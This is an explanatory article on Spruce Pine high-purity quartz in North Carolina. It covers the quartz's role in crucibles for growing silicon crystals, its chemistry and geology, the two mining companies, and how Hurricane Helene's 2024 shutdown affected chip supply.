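# Spruce Pine High-Purity Quartz and the Chip Supply Chain

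## Why silicon for chips is grown in quartz crucibles

High-purity quartz (HPQ) is natural quartz refined to contain less than 100 parts per million (ppm) of impurities. Refiners sell it as a white sand, and its most important use is in crucibles, the glass vessels that hold molten silicon while manufacturers draw out the large single crystals used to make computer chips. The American Ceramic Society estimates that roughly 70 to 90 percent of the quartz for these crucibles comes from around Spruce Pine, a small town in the mountains of North Carolina, where two companies, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, mine it. Almost all silicon for chips is grown in these crucibles, so a long interruption at Spruce Pine could affect even factories that never buy the quartz themselves.

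Crucible makers melt quartz sand into deep bowls of fused quartz, or quartz glass. A wafer maker fills the bowl with polysilicon (silicon refined to extreme purity at chemical plants), melts it, and pulls out a single cylindrical crystal called an ingot. Wire saws slice the ingot into thin discs, called wafers. Siltronic, a wafer manufacturer, laps, etches and polishes its wafers, and for the most demanding uses adds a thin layer of faultless crystal on top. Chip factories build their circuits on that surface. AI processors and the high-bandwidth memory that supplies them with data are made on 300 mm wafers, and SEMI (2026), the industry's trade association, credited demand for these chips with the renewed growth in wafer shipments in 2025.

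### The Czochralski process

The standard way to grow the crystal is named after Jan Czochralski, who in 1916 dipped his pen into molten tin instead of his inkwell and drew out a thread that turned out to be a single crystal. The furnaces that now use this method for silicon are large. One model in PVA TePla's *Advanced Automation*, for crystals 12 to 18 inches wide, is nearly 14 m tall and can be loaded with up to 450 kg of silicon.

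The operator loads the crucible with polysilicon, and heaters around and beneath it melt the silicon under a stream of argon. Silicon melts at about 1,412 °C, according to PVA TePla's *Czochralski Process*. The crucible gets hotter than the silicon because the heat must pass through its wall. *Structural evolution of water and hydroxyl groups during thermal, mechanical and chemical treatment* (Gaweł, Ulvensøen and colleagues, 2020) puts the crucible's temperature above 1,500 °C.

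A pencil-thin seed crystal then touches the surface of the melt, and silicon that freezes onto it continues its lattice. The shock of contact can create dislocations, which are faults in the lattice, so growers begin with a thin neck, a step that *Inverse response behaviour in the bright ring radius measurement of the Czochralski process* (2021) describes. The dislocations end at the neck's sides. Growers then slow the pull to let the crystal widen, keep the diameter constant along the body, and taper the end. The crystal turns at about 15 revolutions a minute and the crucible at about 5, usually in the opposite direction, according to Kiel University's *Segregation Science*. As the melt level drops, the machine raises the crucible so that the silicon always freezes at the same height relative to the heaters.

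SEMI's *Linton Crystal Technologies KX320 300MCZR* describes a recent furnace for 300 mm crystals that takes a 32-inch (81 cm) crucible and grows an ingot body 2.3 m long. A solid silicon cylinder of that size weighs about 380 kg. Kiel University's *Silicon Crystal Growth and Wafer Production* gives the usual pulling rate as a few millimetres a minute. Even at 1 mm a minute, the body takes only about 38 hours to grow, though melting the charge and cooling the crystal add more time. Throughout, the crucible has to hold its shape and avoid contaminating the silicon with its impurities.

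### What the melt does to the wall

Few materials are suitable for holding molten silicon. Fused quartz tolerates sudden changes of temperature and expands very little with heat. Its main advantage is its chemistry. Momentive Technologies' *Crucible Products* points out that it is the oxide of silicon, the element it holds. A perfectly pure wall would therefore release only silicon and oxygen as it dissolved.

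The crucible wall dissolves slowly throughout the run, releasing oxygen into the melt. Some of the oxygen leaves the surface as silicon monoxide, which the argon carries away, and some enters the crystal. A typical wafer contains about 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> oxygen atoms per cubic centimetre, or about 12 for every million silicon atoms. Chip makers often want this oxygen because it forms tiny precipitates deep inside the wafer that trap stray metals away from the circuits. Buyers may specify its concentration to within 10 percent. Growers control it through the rotation rates of the crystal and crucible, the argon flow and, in many furnaces, a magnetic field that changes the currents in the melt.

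Metals in the dissolving glass have no comparable way to escape the melt. They collect there, and a fraction that depends on the element enters the crystal.

The same heat wears the crucible out. Hot glass softens and sags. Warden, Gaweł and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cristobalite Formation in Fused Quartz Crucibles for Czochralski Silicon Production* that the glass also begins to turn into cristobalite, a crystalline form of silica, above about 1,000 °C. An even layer of cristobalite helps stiffen the wall, and manufacturers often coat the glass with barium compounds to produce one. An uneven layer can shed flakes into the melt, and a flake that reaches the growing crystal can destroy its single-crystal structure. In one of their tests, a piece of crucible kept in contact with alumina at 1,500 °C for three hours developed a white crust that was already chipping. Cristobalite also changes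 volume as it cools, which cracks it and the glass beside it. A crucible therefore cannot be reused once it has cooled, and growers who want several ingots from it must refill it while it is hot.

Small gas bubbles in the glass also grow during the run. In *Fused Quartz Crucibles for PV Applications*, Di Sabatino, Hansen and colleagues (2026) cut up crucibles made from three sands before and after one industrial pull. Bubbles grew in all three, but growth in the inner layer, next to the silicon, was substantial only with the standard sand. The other two sands contained 69 percent less potassium, 72 percent less calcium and 87 percent less iron. Purity may not explain all of the difference, since one of the cleaner sands was also finer and the crucible made from the other spent less time in the furnace. One of the researchers works for The Quartz Corp, which has a commercial interest in the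 result.

### Making the crucible

*Silica Crucible With Pure And Bubble Free Inner Crucible Layer* (Kemmochi and Coolich, 2010), a patent application from the manufacturer Heraeus Shin-Etsu America, describes how the crucibles are made. A bowl-shaped mould spins at 70 to 150 revolutions a minute. Natural quartz sand runs in from a hopper, the rotation holds it against the side, and a blade trims it to a layer 15 to 30 mm thick. A second hopper adds 1 to 5 mm of synthetic silica, made from distilled silicon tetrachloride. Electrodes then enter the mould and strike an arc that melts the sand from the inside outwards, while pumps suck air out through ports in the mould.

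Suction removes gas from between the quartz grains and leaves clear glass. Manufacturers want clear glass on the inside of the crucible because a bubble that opens as the wall dissolves can release particles into the melt. They leave the outer layer full of tiny bubbles because these scatter heat from the heaters and spread it more evenly.

The inner layer needs the purest sand because it touches the silicon and partly dissolves in it. Purity also matters because, under the arc, silica evaporates from the hot inner face faster than aluminium oxide does, so natural sand ends up with an aluminium-rich skin where the melt will lie. Earlier manufacturers ground or etched this skin away. Kemmochi and Coolich instead start from grain with less than 0.2 ppm of aluminium, fuse a thin skin at low power, and boil part of it off at the end. *Fumed Silica-Based Ultra-High-Purity Synthetic Quartz Powder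 via Sol–Gel Process* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives a limit of 0.1 ppm for metals in the synthetic lining of crucibles used for advanced chips.

In this type of crucible, the mined quartz makes up most of the glass but does not touch the silicon at the start of the run. It carries the weight at 1,500 °C. Its impurities still matter because they affect how fast the wall softens and because alkali metals move easily through hot glass.

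### Grades of purity and harmful elements

*Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, Goodin's February 2026 summary for the US Geological Survey, defines HPQ as natural quartz with less than 100 ppm of total impurities and adds that some ultra-high-purity products contain less than 10 ppm. Producers more often quote purity as a percentage, where each extra nine means a tenfold cut in impurities. One percent is 10,000 ppm, so 99.99 percent purity leaves 100 ppm of impurities, 99.999 percent leaves 10 ppm and 99.9999 percent leaves 1 ppm.

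Totals also don't show which elements are present, and buyers set a limit for each element. The table compares figures for the Spruce Pine sand that Gaweł and colleagues analysed, figures for the natural grain in Kemmochi and Coolich's patent application, and upper limits for inner-layer sand in solar crucibles. The limits appear beside SMM's *33-inch PV Quartz Crucible Price, USD/piece* (2025), a page from a metals price service.

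| Element (ppm) | Spruce Pine sand | Natural grain in the patent application | Limit for solar inner layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 13 | 6 | 12 |
| Titanium | 1.2 | not given | not given |
| Sodium | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| Potassium | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Calcium | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Lithium | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Iron | 0.2 | not given | not given |
| Boron | 0.1 | not given | not given |

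Including a few smaller traces, the impurities in the Spruce Pine sample total about 17 ppm, which makes it 99.998 percent pure. That is within the limit of under 20 ppm that Gaweł and colleagues give for solar crucibles. It falls short of the 99.999 percent that The Quartz Corp advertises in *High Purity Quartz*, so that figure must describe cleaner material than this batch.

Boron and aluminium atoms have one fewer outer electron than silicon atoms, so each one that replaces a silicon atom in the crystal leaves a "hole" that can carry current. Wafer makers add exact doses of boron to create these holes, and unplanned boron or aluminium from the crucible shifts the wafer's electrical resistance away from what the customer ordered. This used to be a serious problem. *Impurity Incorporation in Czochralski Silicon Grown for VLSI* (1983) reported crucibles with up to 100 ppm of aluminium and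 1 ppm of boron, enough to alter the crystal's doping significantly.

Iron in silicon acts as a trap where moving charges meet and cancel out. In *Impurities in Silicon Solar Cells*, Hopkins reported on a Westinghouse programme that added controlled amounts of metals to silicon and measured more than 7,000 solar cells. Most of the metals shortened the distance that charges travel, copper and nickel damaged the junctions where the cell separates charges, and iron did both. Chip makers also worry about these traps, and their wafer specifications typically keep such metals below 10<sup>12</sup> atoms per cubic centimetre, or about one for every 50 billion silicon atoms.

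The alkali metals (lithium, sodium and potassium) attack the crucible first, loosening the network of silicon and oxygen that stiffens the glass, so the wall sags sooner. They also speed the glass's change to cristobalite. Water in the sand weakens the glass too. Aluminium in ppm amounts instead makes silica more viscous, according to *Abnormal behavior of silica doped with small amounts of aluminum*. Buyers still limit aluminium, partly because of its electrical effect and partly because lithium and sodium tend to accompany it in quartz.

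### How much reaches the crystal

Freezing silicon rejects most foreign atoms. The segregation coefficient, *k*, measures how strongly:

concentration in the solid = *k* × concentration in the melt

The segregation coefficient *k* is about 0.8 for boron. *Effective segregation coefficient of boron in silicon ingots* reports a measured average of 0.786 in Czochralski crystals. For iron, Kiel University gives a *k* of 0.000008.

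Suppose that the dissolving wall has put one boron atom and one iron atom into the melt for every billion silicon atoms. Solid silicon has about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> atoms per cubic centimetre, so one in a billion corresponds to 5 × 10<sup>13</sup>. The first part of the crystal to freeze then contains:

- boron: 0.8 × 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> = 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> atoms per cubic centimetre
- iron: 0.000008 × 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> = 4 × 10<sup>8</sup> atoms per cubic centimetre

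Although the melt was contaminated equally with boron and iron, the crystal contains 100,000 times as much boron as iron. The iron is 2,500 times below the usual limit for metals, but the boron is a problem. In a wafer that should carry 10<sup>15</sup> dopant atoms per cubic centimetre, it causes a 4 percent error, and a customer may allow only 5 percent from all causes.

One boron atom per billion silicon atoms in a 450 kg charge amounts to 0.17 mg of boron. At the 0.1 ppm in the Spruce Pine sample, 1.7 kg of glass would release that much. Spread over the wetted surface of a 32-inch crucible, this is a realistic loss of about half a millimetre. A synthetic lining thicker than that keeps the natural quartz and its boron out of the melt.

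The coefficients hold for slow growth. When the crystal grows faster, it traps more impurity and the effective *k* rises towards 1. *Segregation of impurities in directionally solidified silicon* found a *k* of 0.00008 to 0.00012 for iron with a different method of freezing. That is about ten times Kiel's value, but it would still leave the iron in this example about 200 times below the limit. Rejected atoms also build up in the remaining melt. By the time nine-tenths of the charge has frozen, the concentration of iron entering the crystal has risen tenfold and that of boron by a factor of only 1.6, so growers discard the last part of the crystal.

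### Chip and solar demand

Solar manufacturers use the same process and the same kind of crucible, but with looser limits. They trim the ingot to a near-square and slice it into wafers 0.13 to 0.16 mm thick. To save money, they refill the hot crucible with polysilicon through a feeder and pull another ingot, as *Cz Monocrystalline Silicon Production* describes. The Quartz Corp's *The making of a solar wafer* reports that one crucible produces about eight ingots over 400 hours, and that each ingot can weigh more than 500 kg. A solar crucible therefore has to last far longer than one used for a single chip ingot, and its buyers care about softening and bubbles at least as much as about traces of boron.

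The volumes differ even more. A European target for 2030 is 30 gigawatts of solar production a year, a small part of what the world already makes. Ortega, Gervais and colleagues calculated in *An In-Depth Look at the European PV Ingot-Wafer Supply Chain* that this would need nearly 50,000 crucibles and 80,000 tonnes of polysilicon. That is 1.6 tonnes per crucible, against about 4 tonnes on The Quartz Corp's figures, so eight full-sized ingots per crucible is probably a good run rather than the average.

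The chip industry needs much less silicon than the solar industry. SEMI counted 12,973 million square inches of wafers in 2025, or some 15,000 tonnes of silicon at a thickness of about three-quarters of a millimetre. Losses from sawing and trimming might double the amount needed. The difference in crucible use is smaller, because a chip crucible usually yields less silicon before it is discarded. Chip factories also buy fused quartz for the tubes and other furnace parts that hold wafers during processing. Solar makers are still the bulk buyers, but their orders can fall while those of chip makers hold up. Goodin records a drop in solar demand for HPQ in 2024 that continued into 2025, but expects semiconductors, electronics and fibre optics to sustain the market.

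## Spruce Pine's rock, its purification and its share of world supply

The Spruce Pine district is a belt about 40 km long and 16 km wide in the Blue Ridge Mountains, according to *Geology of the Spruce Pine district* (1962), a US Geological Survey bulletin. Most of its rock is gneiss and schist. The quartz is in bodies of pale, granite-like rock that cut through the gneiss and schist. *Petrogenesis of the Spruce Pine pegmatites, North Carolina*, a Virginia Tech thesis, describes eight larger bodies, called plutons, each covering 1 to 20 square kilometres, with hundreds of pegmatites in and around them.

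A pegmatite is a very coarse-grained igneous rock, and those at Spruce Pine are mainly feldspar, quartz and mica. The plutons are granodiorite, a close relative of granite. Granodiorite here has smaller grains than the pegmatite but the same minerals and chemistry, so both rocks probably came from one magma. Early miners preferred the pegmatites because they could pick out the big crystals by hand. Since the 1940s companies have mostly mined the plutons in open pits, although the trade still calls the ore pegmatite.

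### How the rock formed

According to the usual account of the deposit, given in Sibelco's *The world's purest quartz*, Africa collided with North America about 380 million years ago, friction melted rock deep underground, and a lack of water there kept impurities out of the quartz. The Quartz Corp's *Geology* also starts from the collision with Africa but dates the mountains to 350 million years ago. Alex Glover, who worked for a mining company in the town, wrote an early version of the account. Glover and Taylor (2008), in *Spruce Pine Mining District*, reprinted it in a field-trip guidebook, alongside a study by the petrologist Samuel Swanson that contradicts much of it.

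The date of 380 million years is about right. Zircon crystals take in uranium as they form, and the uranium decays to lead at a known rate. *The Nature and Timing of Acadian Deformation* gives a zircon age of 377.7 ± 2.5 million years for a pluton near the town. Published ages run up to 404 million years, but Stewart (2012), in *Geologic Setting and Tectonic History of the Spruce Pine, NC Mineral District*, considers the zircon ages the most reliable.

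The collision with Africa fits less well as an explanation for the magma. It was part of the Alleghanian orogeny, the mountain-building event that completed the supercontinent Pangaea tens of millions of years after the magma had solidified. According to Stewart, it only pushed the solid rock tens of kilometres north-west. The magma's age matches the earlier Acadian orogeny, but Stewart calls even this link problematic so far south, partly because the southern Appalachians lack the thick sediments that a mountain range of that age should have shed.

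Swanson attributes the melting to thrust faults, which stacked slabs of crust and buried the lower ones deeply. The magma had more aluminium than feldspar can hold, which suggests it came from melted sediments. To find the depth, he sampled a pegmatite about a metre wide in a feldspar quarry. When two kinds of feldspar crystallise together, their compositions depend on temperature and pressure. Swanson worked out the original compositions, calculated which temperatures and pressures would produce them, and compared these with laboratory experiments on the melting of Spruce Pine rock. The calculations and experiments agreed at 650 to 700 °C and at the pressure found 25 to 40 km down. Glover says the rock melted above about 1,100 °C and only 14 to 24 km down.

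A magma that cool almost certainly contained water, because dry granite melts only when it is several hundred degrees hotter. Muscovite, the pale mica in the ore, also has water built into its structure. *Undercooling in Deep Pegmatites* (Swanson, 2010) argues that the magma kept its water as it solidified, which slowed the formation of new crystals and helps explain the large feldspars. The popular account may confuse dry quartz with a dry melt, but finished quartz can contain very little water even if the magma around it was wet.

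The slow cooling came after the crystals had grown. Argon escapes from muscovite until the mica cools to about 350 °C, so potassium-argon dating shows when the rock passed that temperature. These dates are about 100 million years younger than the magma. Glover and the American Ceramic Society treat the 100 million years as the time the crystals took to form. Swanson's evidence indicates that the rock was already solid during that time, and that it deformed and partly recrystallised as it cooled.

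### Why the quartz contains so few foreign atoms

Only a few elements fit into the quartz lattice, the regular framework of silicon and oxygen atoms. In *Quartz chemistry of granitic pegmatites*, Müller, Keyser and colleagues (2021) compared 806 analyses of quartz from 254 pegmatites around the world. Aluminium, titanium, germanium, phosphorus, boron and iron can replace silicon. An aluminium ion has one less positive charge than the silicon ion it replaces, so an ion of lithium, sodium, potassium or hydrogen often sits in a nearby gap and balances the charge.

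The Spruce Pine magma probably supplied few of these elements. It was cool, and quartz takes up less titanium at lower temperatures. Boron and germanium become concentrated in the liquid left as a magma solidifies. Veal (2004) found in *Mineralogy of the Peraluminous Spruce Pine Plutonic Suite* that minerals in the pegmatites had much the same composition as those in the surrounding granodiorite, which is evidence that the pegmatites did not form from an extremely concentrated residue. Perison, Fox and Hollabaugh note in *Elemental Composition and Spectroscopic Analysis of the Spruce Pine Pegmatite* that the parent rock is also extremely low in iron. Much of the iron that was present went into garnet and mica.

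This explanation rests partly on analogy. Müller and colleagues found the purest quartz in pegmatites with a simple, little-evolved chemistry, but they took no samples at Spruce Pine. Their purest examples came from southern Norway, mostly from a different source rock. Slow cooling may also have helped, because recrystallisation can drive fluid and foreign atoms out of quartz, but Swanson did not measure this. Pale granites from melted sediments also occur in other mountain ranges, including the Himalayas, so that origin alone cannot explain why Spruce Pine is unusual.

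### From rock to sand

Impurities between the quartz grains, mainly feldspar and mica, are the easiest to remove. Specks of other minerals and pockets of fluid trapped inside the grains are harder to reach. Most impurity atoms in the quartz's crystal lattice remain however it is refined.

According to Glover, the ore is about 65 percent feldspar, 25 percent quartz and 10 percent mica. Producing a tonne of quartz therefore takes at least four tonnes of rock, which also contain 2.6 tonnes of feldspar and 0.4 tonnes of mica. Goodin lists the first processing steps as crushing, washing and scrubbing, and sorting. Crushing frees the mineral grains from one another, and washing and scrubbing clean their surfaces.

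Froth flotation then separates the minerals. Operators mix the ground ore with water and a chemical that makes one mineral repel water. Air bubbles stick to the grains of that mineral and carry them to the surface, where operators skim them off. They can float off the mica, garnet and feldspar by changing the chemicals, leaving the quartz. Two local feldspar companies, the Tennessee Valley Authority and a state laboratory developed the process in 1949. Before that, workers separated most minerals by hand and discarded nearly all the quartz.

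The other minerals are also sold. Glassmakers use about 55 kg of feldspar in each tonne of bottle glass, and potters and tile makers also buy it. Ground mica goes into the filler for joints between plasterboard sheets. Some of the quartz ends up in concrete or in golf bunkers, including those at Augusta National, which hosts the Masters.

Quartz for crucibles needs further physical, chemical and thermal treatment. The companies keep the details secret, but published experiments show what such treatment can do. In *The Tibet leucogranite as a potential high-purity-quartz raw material*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) report purifying quartz from Tibetan granite that, like Spruce Pine's, probably formed mainly from melted sediments. After crushing, sieving and magnetic separation, they leached the quartz in hot acid, which dissolves leftover minerals and can reach the pockets of fluid through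 cracks. They then roasted it in chlorine, which turns sodium and other metals into chlorides that escape as vapour.

The table shows how one of their samples changed during treatment. The last column gives their figures for IOTA Standard, a grade of Sibelco's Spruce Pine quartz.

| Element (ppm) | Tibetan quartz, untreated | After acid | After chlorine | IOTA Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 60.2 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 16.2 |
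| Titanium | 7.0 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| Lithium | 8.8 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Sodium | 19.4 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Potassium | 6.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Calcium | 74.7 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Iron | 5.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Total, including smaller traces | 183 | 34 | 30 | 20.5 |

Acid removed 99 percent of the calcium, and chlorine removed most of the sodium that the acid had left. Titanium fell by only a quarter. Aluminium fell by two-thirds in the acid and then hardly changed, presumably because the rest was in the quartz lattice. These percentages are rough because the researchers analysed untreated grains with a laser but analysed the treated sand by dissolving it in bulk.

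The Tibetan sand ended up with less sodium than IOTA Standard. Titanium, aluminium and lithium account for about nine-tenths of the difference in total impurities between the two. Good equipment therefore cannot fully make up for quartz that grew with more foreign atoms in its lattice.

IOTA Standard contains about 20.5 ppm of impurities in total, which makes it roughly 99.998 percent pure. (Sun and colleagues print a total of under 19.66 ppm, but their sum leaves out titanium.) Like the Spruce Pine sand that Gaweł and colleagues analysed, it falls short of the advertised 99.999 percent, a figure Goodin repeats for Spruce Pine quartz in general. *Assessment of High Purity Quartz Resources* (Haus, Prinz and Priess, 2012) gives limits for semiconductor crucibles of 10 ppm of aluminium and 15 ppm of impurities in total, and IOTA Standard exceeds both. Sibelco also sells more highly refined IOTA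 grades, which may reach 99.999 percent.

### The two companies

Sibelco, a largely family-owned Belgian minerals company, entered Spruce Pine in the 1970s through Unimin, an American sand producer it acquired. Sibelco lists four sites in the area. It mines and separates the ore at two of them, Quartz and Schoolhouse, and makes HPQ at the other two, Crystal and Red Hill. It exports almost all of its IOTA quartz to Asia.

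The Quartz Corp is a joint venture between Imerys, a French minerals group, and Norsk Mineral of Norway. Haus and colleagues date it to 2011, when Imerys combined its two Spruce Pine feldspar businesses with Norwegian Crystallites, which had a quartz refinery at Drag in Norway. The company still refines Spruce Pine quartz in Norway, so its supply depends on both that plant and the North Carolina mines. It also has a logistics site at Micaville, 18 km west of its Spruce Pine operations. The N.C. Department of Labor's *The Quartz Corp. Hosts NCDOL Representatives at Newly Renovated Yancey County Facility* (2022) describes the site as newly renovated.

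In April 2023 Sibelco said it would spend about $200 million to double its 2022 HPQ capacity by 2025. It estimated that its two ore bodies could last more than 100 years, which suggests that plant capacity limits output more than the amount of ore does. Later that year Sibelco proposed a second, larger expansion that would cost roughly $500 million between 2024 and 2027. It had signed more long-term contracts with solar manufacturers and expected to produce over 70 percent more in 2023 than in 2019.

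The second expansion had only been studied, and solar demand for HPQ then fell in 2024 and 2025. Goodin reports that both companies nevertheless continued their expansion plans in 2025, but does not say how much capacity they added.

The US government's announcement of support for Sibelco in October 2026 was confusing. On October 20 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a rally in North Carolina that the company was going to build "quartz manufacturing". Reuters' *Lutnick announces investment to boost semiconductor production in North Carolina* (2026) quotes him valuing the investment at "hundreds of millions of dollars", without details. According to Lynch's *Trump's latest NC factory announcement completely backfires*, Sibelco told the *News & Observer*, a North Carolina newspaper, that it was awaiting official word from the government and could not comment.

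The Commerce Department then announced letters of intent with four companies for research money under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises the American chip industry. Sibelco's share would be up to $56 million, according to Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026). The company would use the money to develop better ways of purifying and finishing quartz for crucibles and other chip-making equipment.

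The $56 million is federal research money, while Lutnick described a much larger investment without saying who would pay for it. He may have meant Sibelco's existing expansion plans, or the $389 million for all four companies, but neither announcement makes that link. The research money is not final either. When the department signed similar letters with other companies, NIST, its standards agency, said any award would require further checks and approval. As of early December 2026, neither Sibelco nor the department appears to have confirmed a final award or the larger project.

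### Share of world supply

Published estimates of Spruce Pine's share often use the same numbers for different products. The American Ceramic Society gives 70 to 90 percent for crucible quartz, while the *News & Observer*, as cited by Lynch, gives the same range for all HPQ. HPQ also includes quartz for lamp tubes, where Haus and colleagues allow twice as much aluminium as in semiconductor crucibles. More deposits can meet the looser limits, so Spruce Pine's share of all HPQ is probably lower than its share of crucible quartz. Other publications give "over 80 percent", usually without citing a source or defining the market.

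Some writers treat Spruce Pine as the only source. Glover, who then worked for a company mining there, wrote in 2006 that every computer chip in the world depended on Spruce Pine quartz. The American Ceramic Society describes TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, as entirely dependent on it. However, Spruce Pine is not the only source of HPQ in general. Haus and colleagues describe a Norwegian producer that had been mining and refining its own HPQ since 1996, and Goodin lists Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, India and Russia as other sources. Goodin does not say how much these countries produce or whether their quartz is good enough for chip crucibles, so the list does not show how much chipmakers depend on Spruce Pine for the best grades.

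Official statistics cannot verify the percentages, because the US Geological Survey publishes no world total for HPQ and rounds American output to the nearest 100,000 tonnes to avoid revealing the two companies' figures.

Goodin estimates that American producers sold or used about 100,000 tonnes in 2025, at prices from $500 to $12,000 a tonne. That implies a market worth between $50 million and $1.2 billion. The tonnage is rounded and could be anywhere from 50,000 to 150,000, which widens the range to between $25 million and $1.8 billion. The true value must lie well inside these limits because the producers sell a mixture of grades. At an average of $4,000 a tonne, for example, 100,000 tonnes would be worth $400 million.

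The rounding also obscures the trend. Goodin's estimate for 2024 was 200,000 tonnes, so output may have halved in 2025 or fallen only slightly, from just above 150,000 tonnes to just below it.

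## The Hurricane Helene shutdown of 2024 and its effects

In March 2024 Ethan Mollick, who teaches innovation at the Wharton business school, warned on social media that a halt at Spruce Pine would probably bring "a few years of major disruption" while manufacturers scaled up alternatives. In the TechSpot article *Two mines in North Carolina are the world's only producer*, emorphy quotes him as calling the prospect "pretty catastrophic" and wonders whether he was exaggerating. The journalist Ed Conway had raised the same issue in his 2023 book *Material World*.

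Hurricane Helene closed Sibelco's and The Quartz Corp's mines six months after Mollick's warning. Sibelco restarted after two weeks, The Quartz Corp took longer, and no chip maker appears to have lost production. Mollick's warning was about a long closure, however, and solar manufacturers already held more quartz than they needed when the storm struck.

### From shutdown to restart

Both companies stopped work on Thursday, September 26, before the storm arrived, according to the Associated Press's *North Carolina town that produces quartz needed for tech products is devastated* (2024). On October 1, The Quartz Corp (2024) announced that it had reached all its employees. It could not say when it would restart and called restarting a "second order of priority".

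The reporter Horwitz reached the site the next afternoon. In *We've Got a Lot of People Killed Here*, he describes idle earthmovers and no production at either quarry. He runs the news outlet Hunterbrook, whose affiliated investment fund had bought shares in three companies based on its reporting, so his eyewitness account deserves more weight than his view of the market.

Sibelco first reported on the damage in *Progress with Spruce Pine Recovery Activities*, saying that its plants had suffered only minor damage and its finished stock was intact, but that it still needed power. Bloomberg's *North Carolina Quartz Mine Owner Says Helene Damage Was Minimal* (2024) dates the statement to October 4, while Doyle's *North Carolina quartz mines report minor damage from floods* (2024) dates it to October 3. Sibelco restarted production and shipments on October 10, two weeks after the shutdown.

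The Quartz Corp probably restarted its first units in the second half of October, though the date is less certain than Sibelco's. The company was still closed when Sibelco reopened, according to ABC News' *North Carolina maker of high-purity quartz back operating post-Helene*. In a later, undated notice, it reported that its plants were "gradually restarting" and would be back to normal in "a matter of weeks". By the end of October, Imerys (2024), which owns half of the company, also described a gradual return to normal.

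The table is based on each plant's *2024 Annual Water Use Report*, filed with the state of North Carolina. The Quartz Corp filed for its K-T Feldspar plant, and Sibelco filed for Schoolhouse, where it separates ore, and Crystal, where it makes HPQ. The figures are averages for the days on which each plant drew water.

| Water drawn in 2024 (million litres a day) | K-T Feldspar | Schoolhouse | Crystal |
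|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | 2.7 | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| July to September | 0.7 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| October | 0 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| November | 1.1 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| December | 2.6 | 4.6 | 1.6 |

Schoolhouse drew water on 22 days in October, the number of days from October 10 to the end of the month. K-T Feldspar drew none that month, which The Quartz Corp attributed to storm damage. Flotation needs a lot of water, so the K-T Feldspar plant almost certainly separated no ore for at least five weeks, even if other parts of the company had restarted. Pumping is weaker evidence that a plant was producing, because Crystal drew water every day in September, even after Sibelco had stopped work.

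Neither company seems to have announced a date for its return to full output. By November, both Sibelco plants were drawing about 90% as much water a day as in the first half of the year, and K-T Feldspar was close to its earlier rate in December. Sibelco's *2025 Annual Water Use Report* lists Schoolhouse at 5.0 million litres a day, almost the same as before the storm.

The company's financial statements suggest a slower recovery. In its results for the first half of 2025, Sibelco (2025) described its HPQ business as "still recovering from Hurricane Helene", and Sibelco (2026) used similar words for the full year. The company also blamed the US-China tariff dispute, which had disrupted its exports. A year later, when explaining a fall in revenue, Sibelco (2026) said the first quarter of 2025 had been strong for solar quartz. Sales were evidently good for a time within six months of the storm,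 so the later weakness probably came more from demand and tariffs than from broken equipment.

### What failed and what survived

Most of the problems were outside the pits. Sibelco could not run its plants because power lines were down. Doyle reports water outages and washed-out roads in the surrounding communities. Horwitz saw silt and fallen trees across the railway that serves the mines, and satellite images showed that one stretch had slid into the river. Because both companies relied on the same local infrastructure, having two suppliers gave their customers little protection from this storm.

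The quarries are on higher ground, according to TrendForce, a market research firm. Floodwater and mud got in, but an open pit has little that a flood can destroy. The Quartz Corp (2024) reported after its first inspections that the damage was mostly around "ancillary units", meaning supporting equipment. At one of the company's plants, Horwitz found a truck stuck in mud and a jumble of concrete blocks and unearthed cables. Sibelco's main office flooded, but its finished quartz was undamaged.

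Both companies had a commercial reason to reassure customers. Sibelco's quick restart supports its claim of minor damage. The Quartz Corp's description of its assets as "largely preserved" may also be fair for the company as a whole, but the damage kept K-T Feldspar from drawing water for a month.

The town fared much worse than the mines. Floods wrecked shops and restaurants in the centre of Spruce Pine, which had about 2,000 residents, and cut off power, water and telephones. BNN Bloomberg's *Chip Firms Monitoring Quartz Supplies After Hurricane Hits Mines* (2024) gave an early count of at least 166 deaths across six states. Sibelco and The Quartz Corp both reported that all their employees were safe. A council member said about three-quarters of the town worked at the mines or had a relative who did, so the workers needed to restart the plants were also dealing with the disaster at home.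 Up to a quarter of The Quartz Corp's workforce was still helping with local relief when its plants began to reopen. Sibelco supplied fuel and generators, repaired roads, helped restore the town's water and gave $1 million to start a recovery foundation.

### Effects on wafer and chip makers

Companies further down the supply chain expected little harm. GlobalWafers, a Taiwanese wafer maker that supplies TSMC, told BNN Bloomberg that its crucible suppliers had enough inventory and that it would fill all its orders. Transport Topics' *Chip Firms Monitor Quartz Supplies After Hurricane Hits Mines* has similar statements from the chip makers TSMC, Infineon, Samsung and SK Hynix. Topco, a TSMC supplier that processes quartz, was more guarded and said it was reviewing its stocks.

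Independent analysts generally expected little disruption. S&P Global, in *Hurricane Helene*, predicted that existing stocks of HPQ would cover the gap if work resumed within two weeks. Sibelco resumed work exactly two weeks after it stopped. Hutcheson (2024), in *Hurricane Helene and the Great Quartz Shortage Threat*, expected no material effect on chip sales in 2024.

These were forecasts made within days of the storm. The best later evidence is a report from Imerys at the end of October that The Quartz Corp's customers had seen no interruption in supply. The Quartz Corp had stockpiled unrefined quartz at its Norwegian plant, so it could keep delivering while its American operations were shut. No wafer or chip maker appears to have reported lost output since. Wafer shipments also grew in 2025, although the total could have grown despite a brief problem at one factory.

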